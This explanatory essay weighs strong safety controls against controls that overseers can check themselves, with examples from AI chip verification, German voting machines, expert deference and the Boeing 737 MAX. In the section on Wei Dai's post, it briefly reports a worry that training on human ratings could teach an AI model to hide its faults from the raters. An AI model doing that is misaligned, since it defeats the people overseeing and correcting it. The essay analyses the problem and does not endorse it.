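# Strong safety controls versus controls that non-experts can verify

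## Safety controls and what it takes to check one

A safety control is any rule, device or procedure meant to prevent or limit a harm. Examples include speed limits, fire doors and the capital that banks must hold against losses. Some controls protect well but only specialists can tell whether they work, while others protect less but a minister, a judge or an ordinary citizen can check them directly. People have long had to choose between the two kinds in banking, elections and arms control, and more recently in proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI).

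Suppose two governments agree to restrict the training of the largest AI models. Training such a model takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cites this physical bulk as a reason why computing is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. The governments could limit the number of chips in each building, which an inspector could check by counting them. Or they could require security hardware inside every chip, such as circuits that report the chip's location or stop it after a set number of calculations, but only chip engineers can assess those circuits.

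Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compared the two approaches for the narrower job of tracking where chips are. Inspectors who count chips and put up cameras could start almost at once if the host lets them in. Chips that prove their own location, by timing their exchanges with servers around the world, would make most visits unnecessary. But each chip signs its answers with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates physical inspection as deployable today and circuits that count calculations as still in need of research. He cites an estimate that the circuits would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to reach enough chips. Legislators are acting before the engineering is settled. The Chip Security Act,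 a US bill on location checks for exported chips, was heading for the Senate's annual defence bill in July 2026, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office.

### Strength and legibility

The overseer is the person or body that must decide whether to rely on a control. In the chip example, each government is the overseer of the other's promises.

A control's strength is the share of the harm it would prevent if it is what it is said to be and works as described. For example, if unrestricted training would cause 100 units of harm (all numbers here are invented), sound security hardware that cuts the harm to 10 has a strength of 0.9, and a limit on chips that cuts it to 40 has a strength of 0.6. A security chip with a secret defect is still assigned a strength of 0.9, even though it may prevent no harm. An overseer therefore can't choose between the controls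 by comparing strengths alone, because they most need to find out whether each control is genuine and works as described, and the strengths assume that it does.

Verification means establishing whether a control is in place, is the one promised, and does what its makers claim. Writers on arms control and export rules often use the word more narrowly, to mean catching rule-breakers. Scher and Thiergart use "verification mechanisms" to mean those that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, defines verification as getting information that shows, with high confidence, whether someone has violated export controls. The wider sense is more useful here because a control can fail an overseer even when everyone honestly obeys it.

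Legibility is how far an overseer can verify a control with their own knowledge and senses. It comes in degrees, and it describes a control and an overseer together, so the same circuit can be legible to its designer and a blank to the minister who must approve it. (Wei Dai's *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* applies the word to problems instead of controls: a problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can see or understand it.)

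Layers of protection analysis is a method for estimating risk in industrial processes. Engineers who use it count a safeguard towards reducing the risk only if it is effective, independent of the other safeguards and auditable, as the consultancy Primatech explains. This minimum requirement leaves open who the auditor has to be and how much protection to give up for an easier audit.

### Three questions about any control

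An overseer deciding whether to rely on a control has to determine whether it is the right control for the danger, whether it is really installed, and whether it works when someone attacks it. Assessors make a similar check under the *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), a procedure for securing computer systems from NIST, the US standards agency. They determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome", which means meeting security and privacy requirements that somebody has already written down. With a new danger, the overseer also has to ask whether those requirements are any good.

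The limit on chips is an indirect control, because the governments fear a dangerous model and the number of chips is only a proxy for that. The amount of computation in a training run also depends on the chips' speed and how long they run: total calculations = chips × calculations per second per chip × seconds. Nvidia's H100, a common reference point for AI chips, can do at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second of the kind used in training. If a training run gets 40% of that, 10,000 chips reach 10²⁵ calculations in about 29 days. Ansari notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes a model trained with more calculations than that has high-impact capabilities. With a limit of 1,000 chips, the same run takes about 290 days, so the limit on its own slows the developer but doesn't stop them.

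Even a limit on total calculations would have to be lowered over the years because, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*, better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a dangerous capability. An inspector's count may be perfect even when the limit is too high to be useful, and it takes an AI researcher to recognize that. MIRI's *Summary*, the research institute's informal digest of its own report by Scher and Thiergart, calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

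Security hardware could enforce a rule more closely tied to the danger than a limit on the number of chips. Circuits inside a chip have direct access to its code and data, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) observes, so governments could restrict particular kinds of training. Someone must still choose the rule. The paper states that even after proving a model stayed under some number of operations, or scored below some mark on a test, further analysis is needed to show whether that limit has anything to do with the risk. A non-expert overseer needs help with this question under both controls.

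The two kinds of control differ in what it takes to check that they are really installed. Counting chips takes patience, a right of entry and the ability to tell an AI chip from other equipment. Arms inspectors have done comparable work for years. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recounts how thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left it.

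Nobody can check a security circuit by watching it. The hardware designer Andrew Huang described this problem in bunnie studios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, after building an open-source laptop and finding that he could vouch for little of it. Even if a manufacturer published the complete design of a chip with a billion transistors, a buyer would have no practical way to confirm that their chip matches it. The reliable method is to strip the chip layer by layer under an electron microscope, which destroys it. Couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers could also swap a good chip for a bad one between the factory and the user.

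Sampling helps somewhat. If one chip in a hundred is doctored and inspectors may destroy 300 chips picked at random from a large stock, the chance that they pick at least one doctored chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But it still takes a specialist to recognise the doctored circuit through the microscope.

Attack weakens both controls, but in different ways. A government that wants to cheat on a chip limit will put the extra chips somewhere other than the inspected building. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. They concede that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open analysis, that intelligence agencies may do better, and that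 deliberate concealment makes detection harder. So anyone can confirm that one building holds, say, 800 chips, but a count for a whole country is a specialist's estimate.

Attackers of security hardware target the chip itself, and Baker and colleagues describe the record of hardware security features as mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high certification, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon once the chip has left the factory. Some products have become more secure. iPhones, for example, are much harder to break into than they were a decade ago, and Baker and colleagues allow that existing features may turn out to be secure enough. A minister cannot judge whether they are, and specialists can also be wrong,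 as they were when they certified the Intel module.

Calling a control "checkable" is therefore of little use without specifying what the check would establish. It is easy to check whether the chip limit is present in a known building, but hard to check anything else about it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar distinction for decisions that governments make by computer. It uses "procedural regularity" to mean that an agency applied its announced rule consistently in every case. Even complete proof of this would not show a citizen that the rule is a good one.

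### Who is a non-expert

A non-expert is someone who lacks the training or the access to judge how a given control works inside, so the same person can be an expert on one control and a non-expert on another. A citizen using a voting machine is a non-expert. So is a minister, even one with a doctorate in economics, who receives a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. A nuclear physicist whom a rival state asks to trust a sealed instrument is also a non-expert because she cannot look inside it, even if she understands the physics better than the people who built it.

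The minister has the documents but lacks the knowledge to judge them, while the physicist lacks access. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) lists both problems as sources of opacity in computer systems, calling the first technical illiteracy and the second corporate or state secrecy. It adds a third source, which arises from how machine-learning systems work and the scale at which they run. More training for the overseer will not remove this one, because specialists have the same trouble.

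Advisers, training or a simpler control can make up for missing knowledge. Missing access calls for rights of entry, or for a device that both sides examined before it was sealed. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to data centres can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. An inspector on site needs less sophisticated equipment than one who must judge from abroad. But access has limits too, since the owner of Huang's chip can do whatever they like with it and still cannot look inside without wrecking it.

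### Legible, simple and transparent

Simplicity helps make a control legible, though people often confuse legibility with simplicity or openness. Huang's first principle is that complexity is the enemy of verification, so he designed a pocket device for private messages with very few functions. Its keyboard is only switches and wires, which the owner can pull out and hold up to a light. The circuits on its black-and-white screen are large enough to inspect with a cheap microscope, whereas a colour display would have needed a controller chip with millions of transistors.

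But an inspector can't check even a simple device, such as a switch that cuts the power when a door opens, if the host won't let them open the casing. Baker and colleagues therefore treat simplicity as one of several conditions for monitoring devices that rival states might attach to each other's chips. Both sides would also vet the design, and the host would scan the finished devices to confirm that nobody had added anything.

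Transparency, meaning the publication of how a control works, is a separate property. Kroll and colleagues call source code "illegible to nonexperts" and add that even experts often struggle to predict what a program will do by reading it. Machine learning code reveals even less, because it shows how the system learns but not the rule it learned. Professionals can also miss flaws in published code. In 2011, a flaw known as Heartbleed entered OpenSSL, encryption software that protected hundreds of thousands of web servers. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* reports that nobody spotted it for two and a half years, although the code was public and many capable people worked with it regularly.

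Anyone watching a televised lottery draw can see the balls come out of the machine and understand the process well enough to catch crude cheating, though they cannot tell whether someone has weighted the balls. A computer draw is harder to check. Kroll, writing for the LSE, explains that even publishing all the code would not let a reviewer confirm the winner, because the program takes its randomness from passing conditions inside the machine, such as disk activity or the timing of keystrokes, which nobody can recreate afterwards.

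Public code has one large advantage over a public chip design. A program can reduce any file to a short string of characters, called a hash, which changes completely if a single character of the file changes. Specialists can review one copy of a program and publish its hash, and users can have their own computers confirm that they hold the same copy. Huang credits this mechanism for the trust people place in open-source software, and regrets that hardware has nothing like it. The check is easy because it only confirms which program the user has, and users still depend on the reviewers to judge whether the program is any good. Users also need a computer they can trust, since tampered hardware could report a matching hash for the wrong file.

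### Three positions

People disagree about how overseers should choose between strong controls and controls they can check themselves. Some think overseers should rely on controls they can check, even if those protect less. Others would use the strongest control available and rely on specialists to vouch for it, as long as there are good reasons to trust those specialists. A third group wants engineers to redesign the strong control so that a small check, which overseers can do themselves, is enough.

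## The case for controls that overseers can check themselves

The most complete argument for controls that overseers can check themselves comes from a court case about voting machines. On 3 March 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled that machines used in a national election had violated the constitution. Without deciding whether the machines were secure, the judges objected that ordinary citizens had no way to find out.

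### The machines and the rule

About two million people in five German states voted on machines from the Dutch company Nedap in the 2005 election to the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Seedorf (2013), in *E-vote in elections to the German Bundestag*, counted 1,850 machines in a country with 90,000 polling stations and 60 million voters. Voters pressed keys on a panel laid out like the ballot paper, and a small screen showed their choice. The machine stored the votes only on a removable memory cartridge, then added them up and printed the totals at the end of the day.

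A federal testing institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, had examined sample machines, and the interior ministry had approved the design. The manufacturer, Nedap, then declared that each machine it delivered matched the sample. The ministry refused to give the public the test reports because they contained Nedap's company secrets.

People at the polling station could compare the number of votes in the machine with the number of voters who had used it. If 800 people had voted and the printed totals added up to 800, everyone could see that the number was right, but not whether the machine had credited those votes to the right parties. Reading the cartridge again would only repeat whatever the machine had stored.

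Two citizens challenged the election. The machine could print checksums, which work much like hashes, but one of them pointed out that the machine's own program calculated these, so a doctored program could fake a match. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, described tests on a closely related Dutch model. After brief training, a person with a little technical knowledge could swap that model's program chips in under five minutes, and a doctored program could behave normally in a test election. The ministry replied that people can in theory manipulate any kind of election, but that testing, seals and secure local storage together gave enough protection.

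The judges sided with the two citizens. They held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election "reliably and without special expert knowledge". These steps include recording each vote as the voter cast it, assigning it to the right party and adding up the result. Officials may still do some preparatory work out of public view, and other constitutional interests can justify exceptions.

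### Why official testing was not enough

The court reasoned in part that a single fault in the software can affect every machine that runs it, and that people will struggle to notice the fault from outside the machine. By contrast, fraud with paper ballots takes a lot of work, and the high risk of discovery puts people off trying.

Suppose someone wants to switch 20,000 paper votes, equal to 1% of the votes cast on the machines, by changing about 11 ballots at each of 1,850 polling stations. Even if observers have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing the fraud at any one station (an invented figure), the chance that they notice it somewhere is 1 − 0.999¹⁸⁵⁰, or about 84%, assuming detection at each station is independent. Someone who changes the program before the manufacturer copies it onto the machines has to avoid detection only once.

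The ministry argued that local storage would confine any damage to one constituency, since an attacker would have to get past each town's own precautions. That is a fair answer to break-ins, but not to a manufacturer's employee altering the software before delivery. On the other hand, the court gave no figures for how often paper fraud succeeds, so its comparison is plausible but unmeasured. The comparison also depends on voters actually checking, and how well they do that is a separate empirical question.

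The court then decided that specialists could not do the checking on the public's behalf, even if the authorities published the test reports and the program's source code, as the two citizens had asked. Only specialists can evaluate such material, and the tests take place long before the vote. A voter can't tell from a report on a sample machine what the machine in front of them is doing on election day. Opitz-Talidou (2009), in *Unconstitutional use of electronic voting machines*, wrote that the court refused to let trust in an authority's audit replace trust in the voting procedure. She also noted that the judges did not explain how people could come to trust complex computer systems at all.

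The court's final argument rests on the purpose of elections. In a parliamentary democracy, the people use elections to hand power to representatives, and every later appointment and decision by the state draws its authority from that act. The court concluded that the state's duty to run elections properly cannot be enough to make them legitimate, and that voters have to be able to convince themselves that the transfer of power was lawful. Checking also protects an honest result, because it gives officials evidence to refute unfounded suspicions of fraud.

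### Undetected failure and entitlement

This reasoning combines two arguments. The first is that a control many people can examine is less likely to fail unnoticed. The second is that citizens are entitled to check an election for themselves, however good the specialists are.

The two arguments can support different controls. Suppose a laboratory shows that the machines would produce an unnoticed wrong result in one election in 10,000, and hand counting in one in 100. The argument from undetected failure would now support the machines, but the argument from entitlement would still support hand counting, because citizens would have to take the laboratory's word for both numbers.

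The court's decision depended on the argument from entitlement. The court left open whether the machines met the official technical requirements, and said any such defects would matter little compared with the public's inability to check. But it did consider probability when deciding whether the 2005 result should stand. It upheld the result because there was no sign of malfunction or tampering, and because it wanted to protect a parliament elected in good faith.

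This part of the judgment is less convincing. If machines keep no independent record of the votes, one would expect to see no errors whether they worked or not, so the lack of visible errors is little evidence that the count was correct. One of the two citizens had argued that the lack of public checks left no practical chance of proving manipulation. The judges may still have been right to keep the parliament, since dissolving it over a possible error would have done serious harm of its own.

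### Does the entitlement extend beyond elections?

Most people are content to let specialists vouch for aircraft, medicines and bridges. The court's account of elections suggests why voting is different. Voters can replace a government whose bridge inspectors are incompetent, but a faulty election takes away their means of replacing anyone. On this view, citizens are entitled to check the controls that protect their power to remove the people in charge, such as the voter register or the limits on postponing an election. A limit on AI chips would not normally be one of these controls, so the main reason to make it checkable has to be the risk of undetected failure.

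The philosopher John Rawls defended a broader claim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) calls "the doctrine of public rules". Rawls thought we have strong reasons to prefer principles of justice that people can understand and apply, and whose observance others can check. This is partly why he wanted justice to govern the distribution of goods such as rights and income rather than welfare, which nobody can measure accurately.

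Andrew Williams used the same idea against another philosopher, G. A. Cohen, who had argued that concern for the worst-off should guide people's choice of job. Williams objected that people will often lack a public standard precise enough to judge whether someone has chosen wrongly. If a surgeon gives up medicine to become a gardener, for example, her neighbours would need to know which of the jobs open to her would most help the worst-off, and how large a sacrifice she could fairly refuse to make.

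One defence of the doctrine is based on political autonomy, each citizen's interest in understanding and endorsing the rules that constrain them. If that interest is strong, it applies to far more than elections, because the state also imposes banking rules and safety regulations. Critics of Rawls's related idea of public reason doubt that the interest is strong enough to justify setting aside otherwise sound considerations.

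Even if Rawls is right, his doctrine requires less than the German court did. It gives a reason to prefer verifiable principles, but other reasons can outweigh it. It is also most plausible as a requirement that people be able to know how well a rule is followed overall. We can tell how well people obey a rule against littering by looking at how much litter there is, without tracing each wrapper to its owner. Specialists could supply this knowledge for many rules, so the doctrine doesn't obviously require that each citizen be able to check compliance.

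Some controls also stop working if everyone can check the details. The encyclopedia gives the example of a police operation against a local mafia, which will fail if the police announce the date. The government can publish the rule that permits surprise raids and let people debate it, but must keep the schedule secret. The same is true of unannounced visits by arms inspectors.

German judges have accepted a weaker standard outside parliamentary elections. In *Elektronische Wahl zur Satzungsversammlung einer Rechtsanwaltskammer* (2021), the Anwaltsgerichtshof München, a professional court for lawyers, dismissed a challenge to an online election for the assembly that writes the profession's rules. The federal office for information security had certified the voting system. A witness who explained how it worked called it one hundred per cent secure, and the judges found her credible. Voters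 with a legitimate interest could have asked the election committee to recheck the count, but nobody did.

The constitutional judges had rejected rather similar assurances in 2009. The lawyers' court did not explain the difference in terms of power, but it could be defended that way. A lawyers' assembly is subject to laws that parliament makes, so voters outside the assembly can correct its failures through parliament.

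### Small mechanisms

Computer security engineers have their own reasons for preferring controls that people can examine. *Security Design Principles* (2012), a look back at the field, traces a well-known set of principles to Jerome Saltzer's 1974 article on Multics, an early multi-user computer system. A year later, Saltzer and Michael Schroeder expanded the article into a tutorial. One of their principles, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design of a protection mechanism as small and simple as possible.

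Saltzer and Schroeder argued that simplicity is especially important in the parts of a system that control access. Ordinary use reveals most faults in a program, but a fault that lets the wrong person in can go unnoticed for years, because legitimate users have no reason to try what an intruder would try. Engineers therefore have to look for such faults by reading the software line by line and physically examining the hardware, and they can only do this thoroughly if there isn't much to check.

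Suppose careful reviewers still miss an average of one security flaw in every 10,000 lines of code (again, an invented figure), and that the missed flaws fall at random. The probability that a program has no remaining flaw is then e^(−lines/10,000), which is about 90% for a program of 1,000 lines and about 1 in 22,000 for one of 100,000 lines. Adding a security feature can make a program less secure if its code contains more dangerous flaws than the feature prevents. The Chaos Computer Club told the German court that stronger technical protection also makes voting machines more complex, so even fewer people can examine them.

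Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended minimising any mechanism that all users share and depend on. Such a mechanism has to satisfy every user, which is harder than satisfying one. Their advice fits the court's worry about a single program running on every voting machine.

However, economy of mechanism isn't enough to let non-experts check a control. A program of 1,000 lines is much easier for a programmer to review than one of 100,000 lines, but most ministers can't review either. The principle does show that strength and ease of checking don't always conflict, because a smaller mechanism may be both more reliable and open to more reviewers. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a designer with a good reason for a complex mechanism can still use one after extra scrutiny.

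### What the exceptions concede

The court made an exception to its own rule for postal voting, although the public cannot see voters fill in their ballots at home or confirm that nobody is watching or pressuring them. Budurushi and Henning, in *Vote Casting in any preferred Constituency*, report that postal votes rose from 4.9% in 1957 to about 21.4% in 2009, and ask whether the practice still fits the principle of public elections.

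The judges justified the exception by citing the constitutional aim of letting as many people as possible vote. This conceded that the right to check can give way to an aim of comparable importance. They did not think the voting machines served such an aim. The machines might prevent accidental errors, but so could machines that leave a record people can inspect. The constitution did not require faster results, and German officials usually produce a provisional result within hours anyway.

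We can make sense of these decisions by asking whether overseers could get the same benefit without giving up the check. A voter who is too ill to travel may be unable to vote except by post, but a town that wants a quicker count can use other machines that still let people check the result.

Germany also gave up little by going back to paper. *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany*, a case study from the National Democratic Institute, reports that voters found the machines easy to use and that officials needed fewer polling stations and staff. These benefits were mostly convenience, and the court thought paper was better protected against fraud. The judgment is therefore a poor guide to situations where the control that people can check would allow much more harm. Judging those situations requires evidence about how much protection is lost, such as the record of simple rules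 for banks.

The court also allowed electronic machines that leave a separate record of each vote. For example, a machine could print a paper slip that the voter reads before confirming the vote and that officials keep for a recount. Voters could also mark a paper ballot that a scanner counts. *Voting machines*, a page from Germany's federal returning officer, confirms that the judgment is not a general ban on voting computers, though NDI found no later move to introduce machines that comply.

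This concession is a large one, because a voter who can read the slip doesn't need to understand the machine. The machine can be as complicated as its designers like, provided that the paper record is independent of the machine's memory and people can recount it. The interior ministry had objected that the same untrusted machine would print the slips, and that people can tamper with paper. But voters know how they voted and can reject a slip that is wrong. People could still tamper with the slips afterwards, so officials have to guard them as they would ordinary ballots.

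With paper ballots, a citizen can read their own ballot and watch the count in one polling station, but has to rely on strangers to watch the other 90,000. Paper still has an advantage over a certified machine, because anyone can watch the count at any of those stations, including supporters of the party that expects to lose.

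## The case for stronger controls that specialists vouch for

Few controls can be checked by watching them, as a public count of paper ballots can. Nobody can watch a vaccine prevent an infection or a circuit block a forbidden calculation, and overseers who accepted only what they could follow themselves would have to give up much of modern medicine and engineering. In the AI treaty example, a government that chooses the limit on chips because its ministers can't inspect a security circuit accepts 40 units of harm when sound hardware would have left only 10.

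People who would rely on specialists think it is usually a mistake to accept weaker controls so that non-experts can verify them. They want warranted deference, which means relying on someone else's judgement only for reasons that one can state and defend.

### Knowledge on other people's word

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) admitted that he believed countless things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them, but not for all. He argued that a belief can still be rational if the believer has good reasons to think that someone else has the evidence. For example, a minister who cannot assess a toxicology study can still find out whether the toxicologist is competent and did the work.

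Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and five groups then sifted 2.5 million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. If people may rely only on evidence they have assessed themselves, even the authors weren't entitled to believe their result.

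Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson can raise an objection, but only experts can judge whether it is good, so the layperson may have to drop an objection that still seems right to them. He did accept some reasons for refusing to defer: the expert may have a stake in the answer, be lying, or be covering for colleagues. He thought these suspicions matter more to lay people than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments directly. Such suspicions matter a great deal for safety controls, because the person who knows a control best often works for the company selling it.

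This is a good defence of deference in general, but an overseer can only use it after finding the right expert. Hardwig granted that deference stops being rational when a layperson can't find out who the experts are. He also suggested little for cases where experts disagree, beyond trying to rank them or suspending judgement.

### Choosing between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered that problem for a novice who faces two rival experts and has no opinion in the field that they trust enough to choose between them. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might still use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals (including qualifications), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A regulator can use some of these much better than others.

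Novices struggle to judge experts by their arguments because they can't tell whether most of the premises are true, but they can watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps failing to, the first probably knows more. Goldman warned that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. A regulator can reduce that risk by paying a second team to attack the maker's safety argument in writing and giving the maker several weeks to reply.

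Agreement among experts is worth less than the headcount suggests. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However many followers there are, their agreement adds nothing to his word. More generally, if expert X believes a claim H, agreement from expert Y is extra evidence only if

P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is false).

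Someone who accepts 80% of a colleague's conclusions, true and false alike, therefore adds nothing either. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle is true in general and thinks Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Copying could carry some information if, for example, an engineer chooses a colleague with a good record and adopts that colleague's verdict. Still, a regulator will learn more from several reviewers if they work separately until each has reported.

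Qualifications have a similar weakness, because the people who award them check that candidates have mastered the field's methods and beliefs. If the whole field is mistaken about something, its best-qualified members probably are too.

An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs which found that 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap gives a reader who knows no oncology a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that anyone distorted their results, since companies may choose to study their most promising drugs. Regulators can also make experts disclose who pays them, or pay reviewers directly.

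Goldman thought track records may be the best evidence novices have for judging experts, because some expert answers become easy to check with time. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will see whether the astronomers were right. Goldman admitted that jurors can't collect such records during a trial, but a regulator can keep them for decades.

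Track records help least with rare disasters and new technology. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the controls a laboratory certifies later fail. The chance that none of its first 30 fails is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so a clean record of that length does little to distinguish this laboratory from one whose controls never fail. Hardware that would enforce an AI treaty has no track record.

### What explanations can cost

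Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that making experts explain their decisions in terms outsiders can follow can make those decisions worse. This is a problem for overseers who hope to use such explanations to avoid choosing between experts. Outsiders often can't assess an expert's real reasons without the same training, and some of those reasons are hard to put into words. An experienced paediatrician, for example, can see at a glance that a baby needs urgent help. Experts who have to justify themselves to the public will therefore look for reasons the public can understand, which changes what they say and do.

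The mildest result is deception, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill described in 2002. For example, a doctor acts on trained instinct and afterwards writes down an official reason. Nguyen thinks closer monitoring does more damage, because experts stop doing things they can't justify publicly and may end up pursuing the public measure for its own sake. One of his examples is a US State Department report that rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. Reducing poverty also reduces trafficking, but it leaves fewer traffickers to convict, so a country that succeeded this way would appear to be failing.

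If ministers approve only safeguards whose value they can read off a single score, engineers have a reason to focus on raising the score and to drop protections that don't raise it. Preferring controls that non-experts can check may therefore weaken the controls on offer and rule out some strong ones.

But Nguyen's argument applies less to safety engineering than to arts funding or university teaching, which are among his other examples. He accepts that some fields have a "litmus test", a success that outsiders can recognise, such as a bridge that stays up. Some checks, such as reading a printed voting slip, also need no explanation from experts.

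Nguyen would keep transparency because it also exposes corruption and bias, but he would use it only occasionally and leave most routine checking to fellow experts. He concedes that expert regulators don't remove the problem of trust, since the public then has to decide whether to trust the regulators. Specialisation makes this harder. Nguyen cites another philosopher, Elijah Millgram, who holds that even a well-educated expert can't tell real experts from fake ones in a different field. The best remedy Nguyen offers is a chain of trust that starts from something anyone can see. For example, people can see that aircraft stay in the air, so they trust the engineers, who trust materials scientists, who trust certain physicists.

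### Problems that leaders can't see

Overseers who consider only the safety problems they understand may also wrongly conclude that an AI system is safe to release once those problems are solved. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, the computer engineer Wei Dai assumes that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to release a system while they can see an unsolved problem, but may well release it when the only remaining problems are ones they can't see. Solving a visible problem can therefore bring the release forward and leave less time to solve the hidden ones.

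Suppose one team needs four years to solve a visible problem and another needs six to solve a hidden one. Leaders who wait only for the first team will release the system two years too early. If a breakthrough lets the first team finish in one year, the leaders will release it five years too early. Dai concludes that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

Several commenters on the post doubted that leaders would delay a release even for visible problems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release systems regardless, solving a visible problem makes those systems safer without bringing their release forward. Dai answered that the argument would then apply to whichever problems do delay a release. The logic still holds, but the argument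 matters much less in practice if very few problems delay a release.

Dai also discusses a reply drawn from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that people sometimes have to solve a visible problem first to learn what they need to solve a hidden one. Another commenter worried that work on visible problems often makes hidden ones worse. The commenter's main example was training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Such training could teach the model to make its faults harder for the raters to notice.

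By this argument, overseers should not treat a completed checklist as permission to go ahead. The argument only partly supports relying on specialists, because Dai expects problems that are hidden from leaders to be hidden from many researchers too. In a follow-up post, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai suggests that it may be more useful to persuade leaders that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can see. Leaders need no technical training to accept this, but accepting it would not help them decide how long to wait.

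### The Boeing 737 MAX

Critics of deference doubt that overseers can tell when their specialists have failed. Aviation is a good test of this because its specialists had earned so much trust. US airlines went from February 2009 to April 2018 without an accident that killed a passenger. In October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people.

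The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft but lets manufacturers do much of the work. Boeing paid and managed about 1,500 employees who judged, on the FAA's behalf, whether the company's designs met the rules, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. A certification plan sets out how the manufacturer will show that part of a design is safe. The transport department's inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing by late 2016.

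The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. In the version Boeing assessed first, MCAS activated only in extreme high-speed turns, when it received signals of both a steep angle to the oncoming air and a high g-force. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees.

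In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The tail has less effect at those speeds, so the engineers raised the limit on its movement to 2.5 degrees per activation. They also removed the g-force condition, so one faulty angle sensor could now trigger the software. MCAS could activate again after the pilots corrected it. The tail could move only about 5 degrees in that direction, so two full activations without a correction could move it as far as it would go.

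According to the inspector general, Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents that described this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. The training officials had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials about the software.

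The FAA also lacked an important test result. Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS failure within about 4 seconds. Investigators for the US House transport committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to react in a simulator and had called the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew this, but none told the agency. The FAA's engineers had the training to understand MCAS but lacked this information, so in practice they were non-experts about it.

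Approval from other countries added little protection. Foreign regulators relied heavily on the FAA's work, as their agreements with the United States encouraged them to do, so they resembled the followers of Goldman's guru. A passenger who counted dozens of national approvals would have learned little more than from the FAA's approval alone.

Boeing rewrote MCAS before the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. The software now compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time they show a steep angle, and can't overpower the pilots. A month later Congress passed a law that makes manufacturers disclose safety-critical information about such systems. The law also requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and lets it fine managers who interfere with those employees' work. European regulators reviewed the MAX themselves before readmitting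 it in January 2021.

### Were the specialists at fault?

Defenders of deference reply, with good evidence, that the necessary expertise existed and that the failure came from dependence and bad incentives. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS dangerous. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so the company had a strong reason to play the software down. Among employees acting for the FAA who responded to a 2016 company survey, 39% reported possible undue pressure. An outsider who knew nothing about aircraft could have seen that these employees depended on the company whose work they were judging, and Hardwig counts such dependence as a ground for refusing to defer.

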